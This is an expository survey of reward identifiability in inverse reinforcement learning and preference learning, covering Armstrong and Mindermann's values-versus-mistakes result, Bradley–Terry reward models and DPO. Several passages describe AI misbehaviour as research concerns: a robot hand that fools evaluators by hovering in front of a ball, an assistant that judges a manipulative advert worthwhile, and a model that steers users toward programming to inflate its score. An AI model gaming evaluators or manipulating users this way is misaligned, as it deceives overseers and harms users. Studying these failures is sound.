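If one environment leaves the reward too ambiguous, an observer can try watching the agent in others. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study a perfectly rational agent whose reward depends only on the state. They call the ambiguity that no experiment can remove *representational unidentifiability*. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves optimal behaviour the same in every environment, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) can't be told apart. Representational unidentifiability also includes constant rewards, which fit any behaviour. *Experimental unidentifiability* covers rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those observed so far.

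In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through y when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one layout, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. This choice also gives the observer an idea of how much less the agent values y.

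An experimenter who could set the transitions at will would need surprisingly few experiments:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst to best. A binary search finds this point for all the states at once.

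With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, this takes about 30 experiments. Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has this much control over an agent's environment, so they also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a limited set of environments, such as the possible arrangements of walls in a 10 × 10 maze. Their algorithm picks each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as it can. In simulations where the best square was worth 10, the best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

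In cooperative IRL, a human and an agent act together, and the human can resolve the agent's uncertainty. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that this still leaves the reward unidentified when there is only one environment.

### Two may be enough

A noisy agent reveals more per environment. Cao and colleagues consider a maximum-entropy agent with a known β, seen in two environments with different transitions or discount factors. The formula for compatible rewards from the previous section holds in each environment, with a different policy π and value function V but the same reward. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives

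V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = (1/β) log(π₂(a|s) / π₁(a|s)).

The right-hand side is known, and there is one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state. If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, and Cao and colleagues call the environments *value-distinguishing*. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if a potential in the first environment and another in the second could make the same change to the reward, other than adding a constant.

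In the two-state problem, observing a second person with γ = 0.9 is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. If both people enjoy the work, each heads for B 73% of the time. If both have the signing-bonus reward, the first still heads for B 73% of the time, but the second does so only 35% of the time. Any difference between the potentials of A and B changes the second person's choices.

Observing one person who faces a deadline can identify the reward without observing a second person. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues about tasks of fixed length, in which the reward for each move doesn't change over time and the observer knows the reward for finishing. If there is no reward for finishing, the agent's choice on the last move depends only on the immediate reward. Someone who enjoys the work then heads for B 73% of the time, and someone with the signing-bonus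 reward does so 95% of the time. For longer tasks, identifying the reward also requires that the agent can reach every state at a common time and that its possible paths are varied enough.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' condition into a test that a computer can run. The test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side for each action a, then stacks the results for all the actions. Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The two-state problem needs a rank of 3, which discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 provide. A similar test works for three or more experts.

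Passing the test doesn't help much if the environments are nearly the same. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, the two-state problem still passes, but the second person now heads for B 73.1% of the time if she enjoys the work and 72.3% if she doesn't. An observer would need more than 10,000 of her decisions to tell the two cases apart reliably, compared with a few dozen when her discount factor is 0.9. Using estimated transition probabilities adds to the problem, because a small error can change the rank of a matrix.

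Some problems fail the test however many experts the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather or a stock price, which changes over time without being affected by the agent's actions or by the other variables. Suppose an office worker can choose her clothes but not the temperature. Her choices show which clothes she prefers at each temperature, but not how much she dislikes a cold office. A system that recommends clothes can work without knowing how much she dislikes the cold, but a system that controls the heating can't.

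A system doesn't always need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which data from several experts are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features also makes it easier to identify, because there are fewer unknowns, but the assumption has to be true.

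### The reward has to stay the same

All these methods assume that the reward is the same across environments and experts. Suppose the impatient person took the job for the bonus, while the patient one enjoys the work, and both head for B 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a shared reward will conclude that both enjoy the work, and will be wrong about the impatient person.

Sometimes the observer can detect the mistake of assuming that two people share a reward, because no single reward fits both. In this case one does, so the data don't reveal the mistake. Watching one person in two settings avoids the comparison between people, but what she wants may change after she moves to another city or changes jobs. The observer must also know each discount factor from another source, and could easily mistake a difference in patience for a difference in taste.

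### When other people respond

So far, the environment has changed for reasons unrelated to the learner, but in a game the learner may change it by using what it has learned. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. In one example, a ranger chooses patrols and a poacher reacts to them. The ranger wants to infer the poacher's reward to patrol better.

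Suppose a ranger patrols a valley on half of all days, and a poacher decides whether to raid it or stay at home, which is worth 0. One kind of poacher gets 6 from a raid on a day without a patrol and −2 on a day with one. Another gets 2 either way, because patrols don't bother him. Both average 2 per raid, so they raid equally often, and the ranger cannot tell which one he faces, however many raids he observes. If he now patrols on 90% of days, a raid is worth −1.2 to the first poacher and still 2 to the second. The ambiguity does no harm while the patrols stay the same, but it matters once the ranger uses his conclusions to change them.

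Bergerault and colleagues require the reward to be *strategically identifiable*, a weaker condition than recovering the exact reward. It means that the leader's best policy against the inferred reward is close to the best against the true one. Even this can be impossible if the leader uses a fixed policy. They construct a game in which no algorithm can guarantee, with probability above one half, a result within a certain distance of the best, whichever fixed policy the leader uses and however many responses it observes.

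Their remedy is for the leader to deliberately vary its policy so that the follower's responses reveal more about the follower's reward. After K interactions, the shortfall from the best result is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many interactions. They prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case.

The guarantee assumes that the follower has a fixed reward made up of known features and responds to each policy on its merits, with some random error. A poacher who realized that the patrols were an experiment could hold back for a season, and the ranger would learn the wrong reward.

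## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

The results so far assume that the observer knows how a person gets from a reward function to behaviour, including what kind of errors the person makes. People procrastinate, act out of habit, misjudge odds and overlook things. An observer who doesn't know which of these someone is prone to can't tell whether a choice reflects what the person wants or a failure to get it.

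Suppose that Sam takes cake rather than fruit at the office canteen every day. Here are three explanations.

| | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How Sam chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option |
| Fruit-lover | 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are |

An assistant that orders Sam's lunch should order cake if Sam loves cake and fruit if Sam loves fruit. If Sam chooses only out of habit, the assistant might as well order whichever is cheaper.

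### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The resulting policy is p(R). They assume, in the observer's favour, that she already knows this policy in full, so observing the person further would teach her nothing. She must then split the policy into a planner and a reward function, and any pair that produces the right policy is compatible with the data.

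They then show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof only needs a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed policy. Sam's habit is such a planner, because it leads him to the cake whether he loves cake, hates it or is indifferent to it. Without an assumption about the planner, his behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

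Amin and Singh showed that watching a rational person in several environments can reveal much about her values, but this doesn't help separate a person's values from her mistakes. For any planner, we can define a reversed planner that treats every reward as its negative. If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is the same in every environment. If a person always chose the worst option by her own values, Amin and Singh's experiments would recover the reverse of those values.

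Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A complete record of a person's behaviour corresponds to the "is", and the reward function that an assistant should pursue on their behalf corresponds to the "ought".

### How badly can an assistant do?

An assistant that can't tell whether Sam prefers cake or fruit might try to limit the worst outcome. Say that his favourite is worth 1 and the other option −1. If the assistant always orders cake, Sam gets the best possible result if he prefers cake, but −1 a day instead of 1 if he prefers fruit. Researchers call this shortfall from the best possible return *regret*, and here it is 2 a day, the largest possible. If the assistant alternates between cake and fruit, the average regret is 1 a day whichever he prefers, and no policy can guarantee less.

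Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

The argument uses the reward function R that allows the largest regret, which is the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R. The assistant's return lies somewhere in that range. Its distance from the best return is its regret under R, and its distance from the worst is its regret under −R, because changing the sign of every reward turns the worst return into the best. These two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

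This is a worst case. An assistant that is 99% sure that Sam likes cake should order cake, and its expected regret will be small. But it can't get that confidence from Sam's behaviour, because both explanations predict the behaviour perfectly.

The ambiguity gets more dangerous when the assistant can influence Sam. Suppose it shows him a manipulative advert and he starts buying energy drinks. He may now want them and be buying them rationally, or he may want what he always wanted and the advert has overridden his judgement. Both explanations fit his purchases. Even an assistant that considers the first explanation unlikely may calculate that the advert is worthwhile, if energy drinks are much easier to supply than whatever Sam wanted before. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to count an action as overriding someone's reward function if it leads them to behave in a way that has high regret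 under that function. They admit that by this definition an assistant also overrides Sam's reward function if it fails to make him perfectly rational, and that their formalism does not yet account for mental integrity or self-determination.

### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One might hope to use the same rule to reject the theory that a person loves fruit but always chooses the option they like less.

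Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then extend the three explanations to cover Sam's whole life. In the first, everything he does, including dropping his tray, is exactly what he wants at that moment. In the second, everything he does is what he least wants. In the third, he wants nothing and just acts as he does. They call these three pairs *degenerate*, and none of them would be useful to an assistant.

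All three degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Suppose someone writes the shortest program for any compatible planner and reward. Running that planner on that reward yields Sam's policy. A few more lines of code can then turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to everything else. So each degenerate pair is at most a few lines longer than the shortest possible explanation. Reversing a planner and its reward takes only two minus signs, so if there is a sensible account of Sam's values, an account with all of those values reversed is almost as simple.

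Both proofs assume a programming language in which these operations are short. They need this assumption because one could design a language in which the right answer has the code "00" and everything else is enormously long. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, but building the right answer into the language would assume what the observer is trying to find out.

Two explanations that are almost equally simple can still differ greatly in probability. In a common form of the simplicity preference, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits would make one explanation about a thousand times more probable than the other. But there's no reason to expect the difference to favour the right explanation. For example, "take the option with the highest reward" and "take the option with the lowest reward" need about the same amount of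 code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a reasonable account of someone's values, meaning one that matches human judgements about what is rational, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture, and their case for it is qualitative. A reasonable account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to contain many such facts. It would also contain choices that the person's behaviour doesn't determine, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one that others accept, which is some evidence that there isn't one.

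I think the first argument is the least decisive on its own, because Sam's policy already includes how much he'll pay for chocolate after seeing a large number.

The disagreement about mistakes matters more, because it concerns information that no record of behaviour contains. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable account were as simple as the degenerate ones, a preference for simplicity couldn't identify it. If the conjecture is true, that preference would favour the degenerate accounts.

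Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either. Nor does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone, because each degenerate pair has nearly all of its complexity in one of the two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could build a new degenerate pair by treating half of Sam's life as habit and the other half as perfect wish fulfilment.

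### Can a system learn the planner?

Paul Christiano had reached a similar difficulty from the engineering side in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay from his blog on AI control. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this "easy" problem wide open.

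Christiano argues that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't help separate values from mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of Sam would order cake whenever he would, even when that is a mistake. To do better than Sam, a system needs information about which parts of his behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. The Google Maps system is an example. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain.

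In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming a particular bias. They trained a differentiable planner, a planning program whose settings a computer can adjust gradually to fit the demonstrator's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an earlier version of the work, describe two ways to start such a method. Researchers can assume that the planner is close to noisily rational, or they can train it on examples that show what planner to learn. Both approaches use information from outside the behaviour being explained.

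Learning the planner could give a better estimate of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the differentiable planner only approximated exact planning, and the loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a middle ground between flexible learning and known human biases. Better neural networks might shrink the approximation error, so this 2019 result is weak evidence about what is feasible now. They wouldn't remove the need for a starting assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even with perfect learning.

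### What people assume about one another

People often agree about what someone wanted and what was a mistake. When someone drops a tray in a canteen, nobody thinks it was deliberate. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as well as machines, so they conclude that this agreement must depend on shared assumptions that don't come from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

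The theorem implies that a system needs some normative assumptions to learn a person's values, not that the person has no values or that nobody can know them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for the system to learn the rest from data.

Asking Sam what he wants doesn't by itself separate his values from his mistakes, because what he says is also behaviour. Suppose he eats cake at lunch, then says that he prefers fruit and is annoyed with himself. If his planner, the process that turns his values into actions, can make him choose the worse option, it could also make him lie about which one he prefers. His answer becomes evidence once we assume that people are mostly honest and know what they want, which seems a safe enough assumption for a choice about lunch.

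Relying on shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake is less safe in other cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a set of gambles where many people's choices violate a standard axiom of decision theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of survey questions can change what people say they value. Shared assumptions may therefore work well for accidents like dropping a tray but poorly for decisions about how much risk to take with a pension, where someone might most want advice.

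Another proposal is to explain biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy, suited to our ancestors' environments. This could give an observer some idea of which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann object that doing this in practice seems extremely difficult, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as what evolution selects for, which they certainly aren't.

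### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but her opponent, Bob, is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. These rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call, so the call doesn't show which one she has, though evidence other than behaviour might.

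Alice's reasoning would distinguish the two versions. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read these steps would know whether she wants to win or lose, even though the single decision doesn't reveal it.

But we have to know what the steps mean. If Alice were a program, someone would have to check that a variable labelled "chance of winning" tracked her chance of winning. A human brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out which activity represents what. Evidence about these steps can still reduce the ambiguity a good deal, because it rules out planners that produce the same behaviour as Alice through different steps. Using it replaces a broad assumption about Alice's rationality with narrower ones about how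 to interpret her brain activity.

### How wrong can the model be?

Any practical method needs a model of how people choose, and that model will be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The practical question is whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

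Hong and Bhatia (2022) argue in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that whether a person's values can be told apart from their mistakes depends on the kind of error. They construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Their experiments on control tasks, with simulated and human data, support the theory.

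A choice between two options shows how both results can hold. Suppose the probability of taking the better option is a logistic function of the difference in reward. When that probability is between 10% and 90%, an error of one percentage point in it changes the inferred difference by at most about 0.11. Near certainty, the inferred difference is much more sensitive to error. A person who takes the better option 99.9% of the time appears to value it 6.9 more than the other, and one who takes it 99.9999% of the time appears to value it 13.8 more. A stray habit could easily explain the gap between these two people, which is less than one choice in a thousand.

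Some errors do little harm. An observer who assumes the wrong β for a noisy agent misjudges how much is at stake but still ranks policies correctly. Other errors reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which a mistake about the available options could be catastrophic. If the canteen runs out of fruit every day before Sam arrives, his choosing cake is no evidence that he prefers it, but an observer who assumes that there was fruit will become surer every day that he does. Skalse and Abate themselves derive exact conditions for how far behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

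A person's bias can help an observer infer her values if the observer understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole with rewards on either side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about her optimism learns more from her than from the rational person. An observer who assumes she is rational would draw the wrong conclusion from the same behaviour.

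### People whose plans change

Most IRL methods use *exponential* discounting, the kind described so far, but a large body of behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting fits people's choices better. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so with k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. Someone deciding whether to buy values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

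A person can act on preferences like these in several ways. A *resolute* person keeps to her original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* person buys it and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she won't exercise and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate don't try to settle which best describes people.

An observer who wrongly assumes exponential discounting will misread the naïve person. She paid for a membership and never used it, so he must conclude that paying was no loss to her, and perhaps that she enjoys being a member. He will miss the 30 she hoped to gain.

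Knowing how she discounts isn't enough either. Here are two reward functions for a naïve person with k = 1.

| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, the membership looks 1 unit better than going home when she is deciding whether to buy it, but exercise looks 1 unit worse when she is at the gym. If she makes random errors with β = 1, either reward function leads her to buy the membership 73% of the time and, once at the gym, to exercise 27% of the time.

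An adviser who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would treat the two cases differently. If she wants to be fit, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so he should help her exercise. If she likes being a member, going straight home is worth 1 and exercising first is worth only 0.1, so he should leave her alone. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment where tasks end after a limited number of steps, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behavior but calls for different advice, unless the adviser gives the next step the same relative weight as the person does.

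Asking what she would do if she discounted exponentially also involves a normative assumption. It gives the preference she showed when she bought the membership priority over the one she showed when she went home, although her behaviour reflects both.

### False beliefs

People can also choose badly because they misjudge what they see, which is a particular problem when they evaluate the work of AI systems. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system that is trained to match such approval learns to place its hand in front of the ball.

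Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback in terms of what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe each piece of behaviour by the strengths of certain features and give each feature a reward. To get the behaviour's true value, they multiply each feature's strength by its reward and add the results. The evaluator's score is calculated with the same rewards, but with the feature strengths she believes are present.

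One of their examples is computer code with security holes. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer values working code at 3 and a security hole at −5. She sees a working program, misses its hole and gives it 3, although it is worth −2 by her own standards. An observer who assumes that she saw everything will conclude that she doesn't mind security holes. An observer who knows that she missed the hole avoids this mistake but learns nothing about how she values holes. If she never notices any, her scores are compatible with a reward function that assigns holes a positive value.

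The remedy is to add a program whose hole she does notice. From her score of −2, the observer works out that a hole lowers a score by 5, and he can then correct her score for the first program. In general, ambiguity remains if the rewards can be changed in a way that leaves every score the same but alters the true value of some possible behaviour. It disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are weighted sums of the features that the evaluator believes she saw. She can be wrong about many examples, provided that the observer knows how she is wrong and that her beliefs cover every feature that matters.

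This condition is demanding because the observer must know the evaluator's beliefs, which are part of her planner. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify these beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They make a preliminary suggestion to build such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical and assumes that evaluators can score behaviour with exact numbers, although an appendix considers choices between options.

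### Learning from people who are never optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on the size of people's errors, rather than a detailed model of them. The method combines demonstrations from several people, none of whom needs to be good at the whole task. For each demonstrator, someone declares an upper limit ε on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best. The method then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

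Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, provided that the declared limits are true. Kim and colleagues prove that the set comes close to the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator if some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The set can also come this close when no demonstrator is near optimal, if together they expose the flaws in every wrong reward. For example, two cooks can together show what a good meal is if one makes good sauces and the other makes good pastry.

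Their experiments used simulated demonstrators in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers scored the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the best possible score, so 0 would be perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall for their method dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. The shortfall for a maximum-entropy method barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits what the demonstrators do most often, and most of them ignore most of the portals.

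A second experiment fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool and made mistakes with the others. The model scored the optimal answer above an answer with at most one error 64% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75% when trained on five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

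The method's success depends on ε. Kim and colleagues scale rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, so no one can fall short by more than 1. If ε is 1, Sam's choice of cake rules out nothing, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If ε is 0.1, the reward for fruit can exceed the reward for cake by at most 0.1, which rules out a strong preference for fruit but not a mild one. The method is then wrong if Sam does strongly prefer fruit.

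When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. Held-out demonstrations can show whether a reward predicts Sam's lunches, but they can't distinguish between the three explanations in his table, which all predict his lunches perfectly. To check the reward itself, someone has to judge which lunches are good for him.

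## What do comparisons between two options determine?

An evaluator can judge Sam's lunches by looking at two of them and saying which is better for him. Preference learning relies on comparisons like this, including between clips of a robot or answers from a language model. Suppose for now that the comparisons come from one evaluator, or from several who agree, and that every evaluator sees both options clearly. Even then, the comparisons don't fully determine an evaluator's reward function. How much they determine depends on which options she compares and what kind of errors she makes.

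### Better, but not how good

Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If she preferred answer wᵢ to answer lᵢ in the i-th comparison, on prompt xᵢ, the logarithm of the likelihood of all her choices is

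log L(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ)).

Developers train a reward model by maximizing this sum. Suppose we add a number f(x), which can differ between prompts, to the reward of every answer to prompt x. Both rewards inside the brackets rise by f(xᵢ), so their difference and the likelihood stay the same. Even unlimited comparisons therefore can't determine f, which leaves an arbitrary constant in the rewards for each prompt.

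Suppose a reward model gives two poems about autumn scores of 2 and 0, and two programs for sorting a list scores of 1 and 0. If we add 10 to both programs' scores, the model still predicts that an evaluator will prefer the first poem to the second 88% of the time and the first program to the second 73% of the time. But the worse program now scores higher than the better poem, so a developer can't use the scores to tell whether the language model is better at poems or at programs.

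*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons among a fixed set of items determine all their ratings up to one shared constant if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, which means that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Chess players meet enough opponents to form such chains, so their ratings are comparable. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain leads from a poem written for one prompt to a program written for another. A trained reward model will still score both. Even though one network computes both scores, they are comparable only if the reward depends only on qualities that vary between answers to the same prompt, and comparisons within a prompt can't confirm that.

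A developer who only needs to choose between answers to one prompt can ignore the missing constants. But they affect the result if the developer withholds every answer that scores below zero, or averages scores by topic to see where the model needs work. They also matter in conversations, where an answer influences what the user writes next. If a developer trains the model on the sum of its scores over a conversation, and every answer to a programming prompt gets an extra 10, the model can raise its total by steering the user towards programming. The constants correspond to the values V(s) that behaviour does not determine in IRL.

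### Why direct preference optimisation works without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can skip the separate reward model because the constants cancel within each prompt. Let π_ref be the fine-tuned model and τ the weight of the reinforcement learning stage's penalty for drifting away from it. The best policy for a given reward is then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

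where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it requires summing a term over every possible answer. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Developers can therefore replace the reward in the likelihood with the other term and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

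*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that restricting rewards to the form τ log(π/π_ref) loses no generality. Two rewards count as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy, and every class of equivalent rewards has a member of this form.

For example, suppose the fine-tuned model gives each of two answers half the time, and τ = 1. If their rewards are 2 and 0, the trained model gives them 88% and 12% of the time, and their scores τ log(π/π_ref) are 0.57 and −1.43. Rewards of 12 and 10 produce the same scores. When all the answers to a prompt are equally good, or equally bad, they all score 0. The scores therefore show how an answer compares with the fine-tuned model's other answers to that prompt, and a bad answer can score high if the others are worse.

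### Errors reveal the strength of a preference

A patient with a painful knee may end up with no relief, partial relief or full relief. Here are two sets of rewards she might have for these outcomes, with the choices that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from each.

| Rewards for no, partial and full relief | Chooses partial over none | Chooses full over partial | Chooses full over none |
|---|---|---|---|
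| 0, 1, 3 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 0, 2, 3 | 88% | 73% | 95% |

If she never made an error, she would always choose more relief over less, and her choices would be the same in both rows. They would give only *ordinal* information, the order of the outcomes. Now suppose that physiotherapy reliably brings partial relief, while an operation brings full relief half the time and no relief otherwise. The operation is worth 1.5 in either row, but physiotherapy is worth 1 in the top row and 2 in the bottom row, so she should have the operation in the top row and physiotherapy in the bottom row. Choosing the right treatment therefore requires *cardinal* information, the size of the gaps between outcomes. Her errors provide it, because she makes more of them when two outcomes are close in value.

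Skalse and colleagues work out what different kinds of comparison leave undetermined about the reward function when the options are courses of behaviour and the evaluator judges them by their return. In the table below, a whole course runs from the start of the task, while a fragment can start anywhere and have any length, including zero. Known noise means that the evaluator's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β.

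| The evaluator compares | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with known noise | Nothing |
| Whole courses, with known noise | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Fragments, without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and at most any change that keeps their order and keeps zero at zero |
| Whole courses, without errors | At least the scale and the same potential shaping |
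| Gambles over whole courses, without errors | Exactly the scale and the same potential shaping |

(Rewards for moves that can't happen always remain open, and comparisons of whole courses also leave open the rewards for moves that the agent can never reach.)

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely because the evaluator can compare a single move with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is 0 by definition. If she prefers the move with probability P, its reward is (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)). Such comparisons could show whether Maya likes trees or hates traffic. With β = 1, she would choose turning into the park over nothing at all 88% of the time if she likes trees and 50% of the time if she hates traffic. Comparing whole walks home wouldn't help, because the two explanations differ only by potential shaping. However, a real person might not be able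 to make sense of a comparison with nothing at all.

When comparisons of fragments are error-free, the remaining ambiguity depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment in which two moves have rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Making the first move twice gives a return of 1 + γ, so the evaluator is indifferent between that and making the second move once. This indifference fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their scale undetermined. In another environment, one move has a positive reward and the others have zero reward, so any positive value for that move's reward fits the evaluator's choices.

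If an evaluator makes no errors, comparisons that include gambles determine the gaps between her rewards. If the patient's rewards were 0, 1 and 3, she would be indifferent between physiotherapy and an operation with a one-in-three chance of full relief, whereas if they were 0, 2 and 3, the chance would have to be two in three. This follows from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Amin and Singh's experiments with rational agents used the same method.

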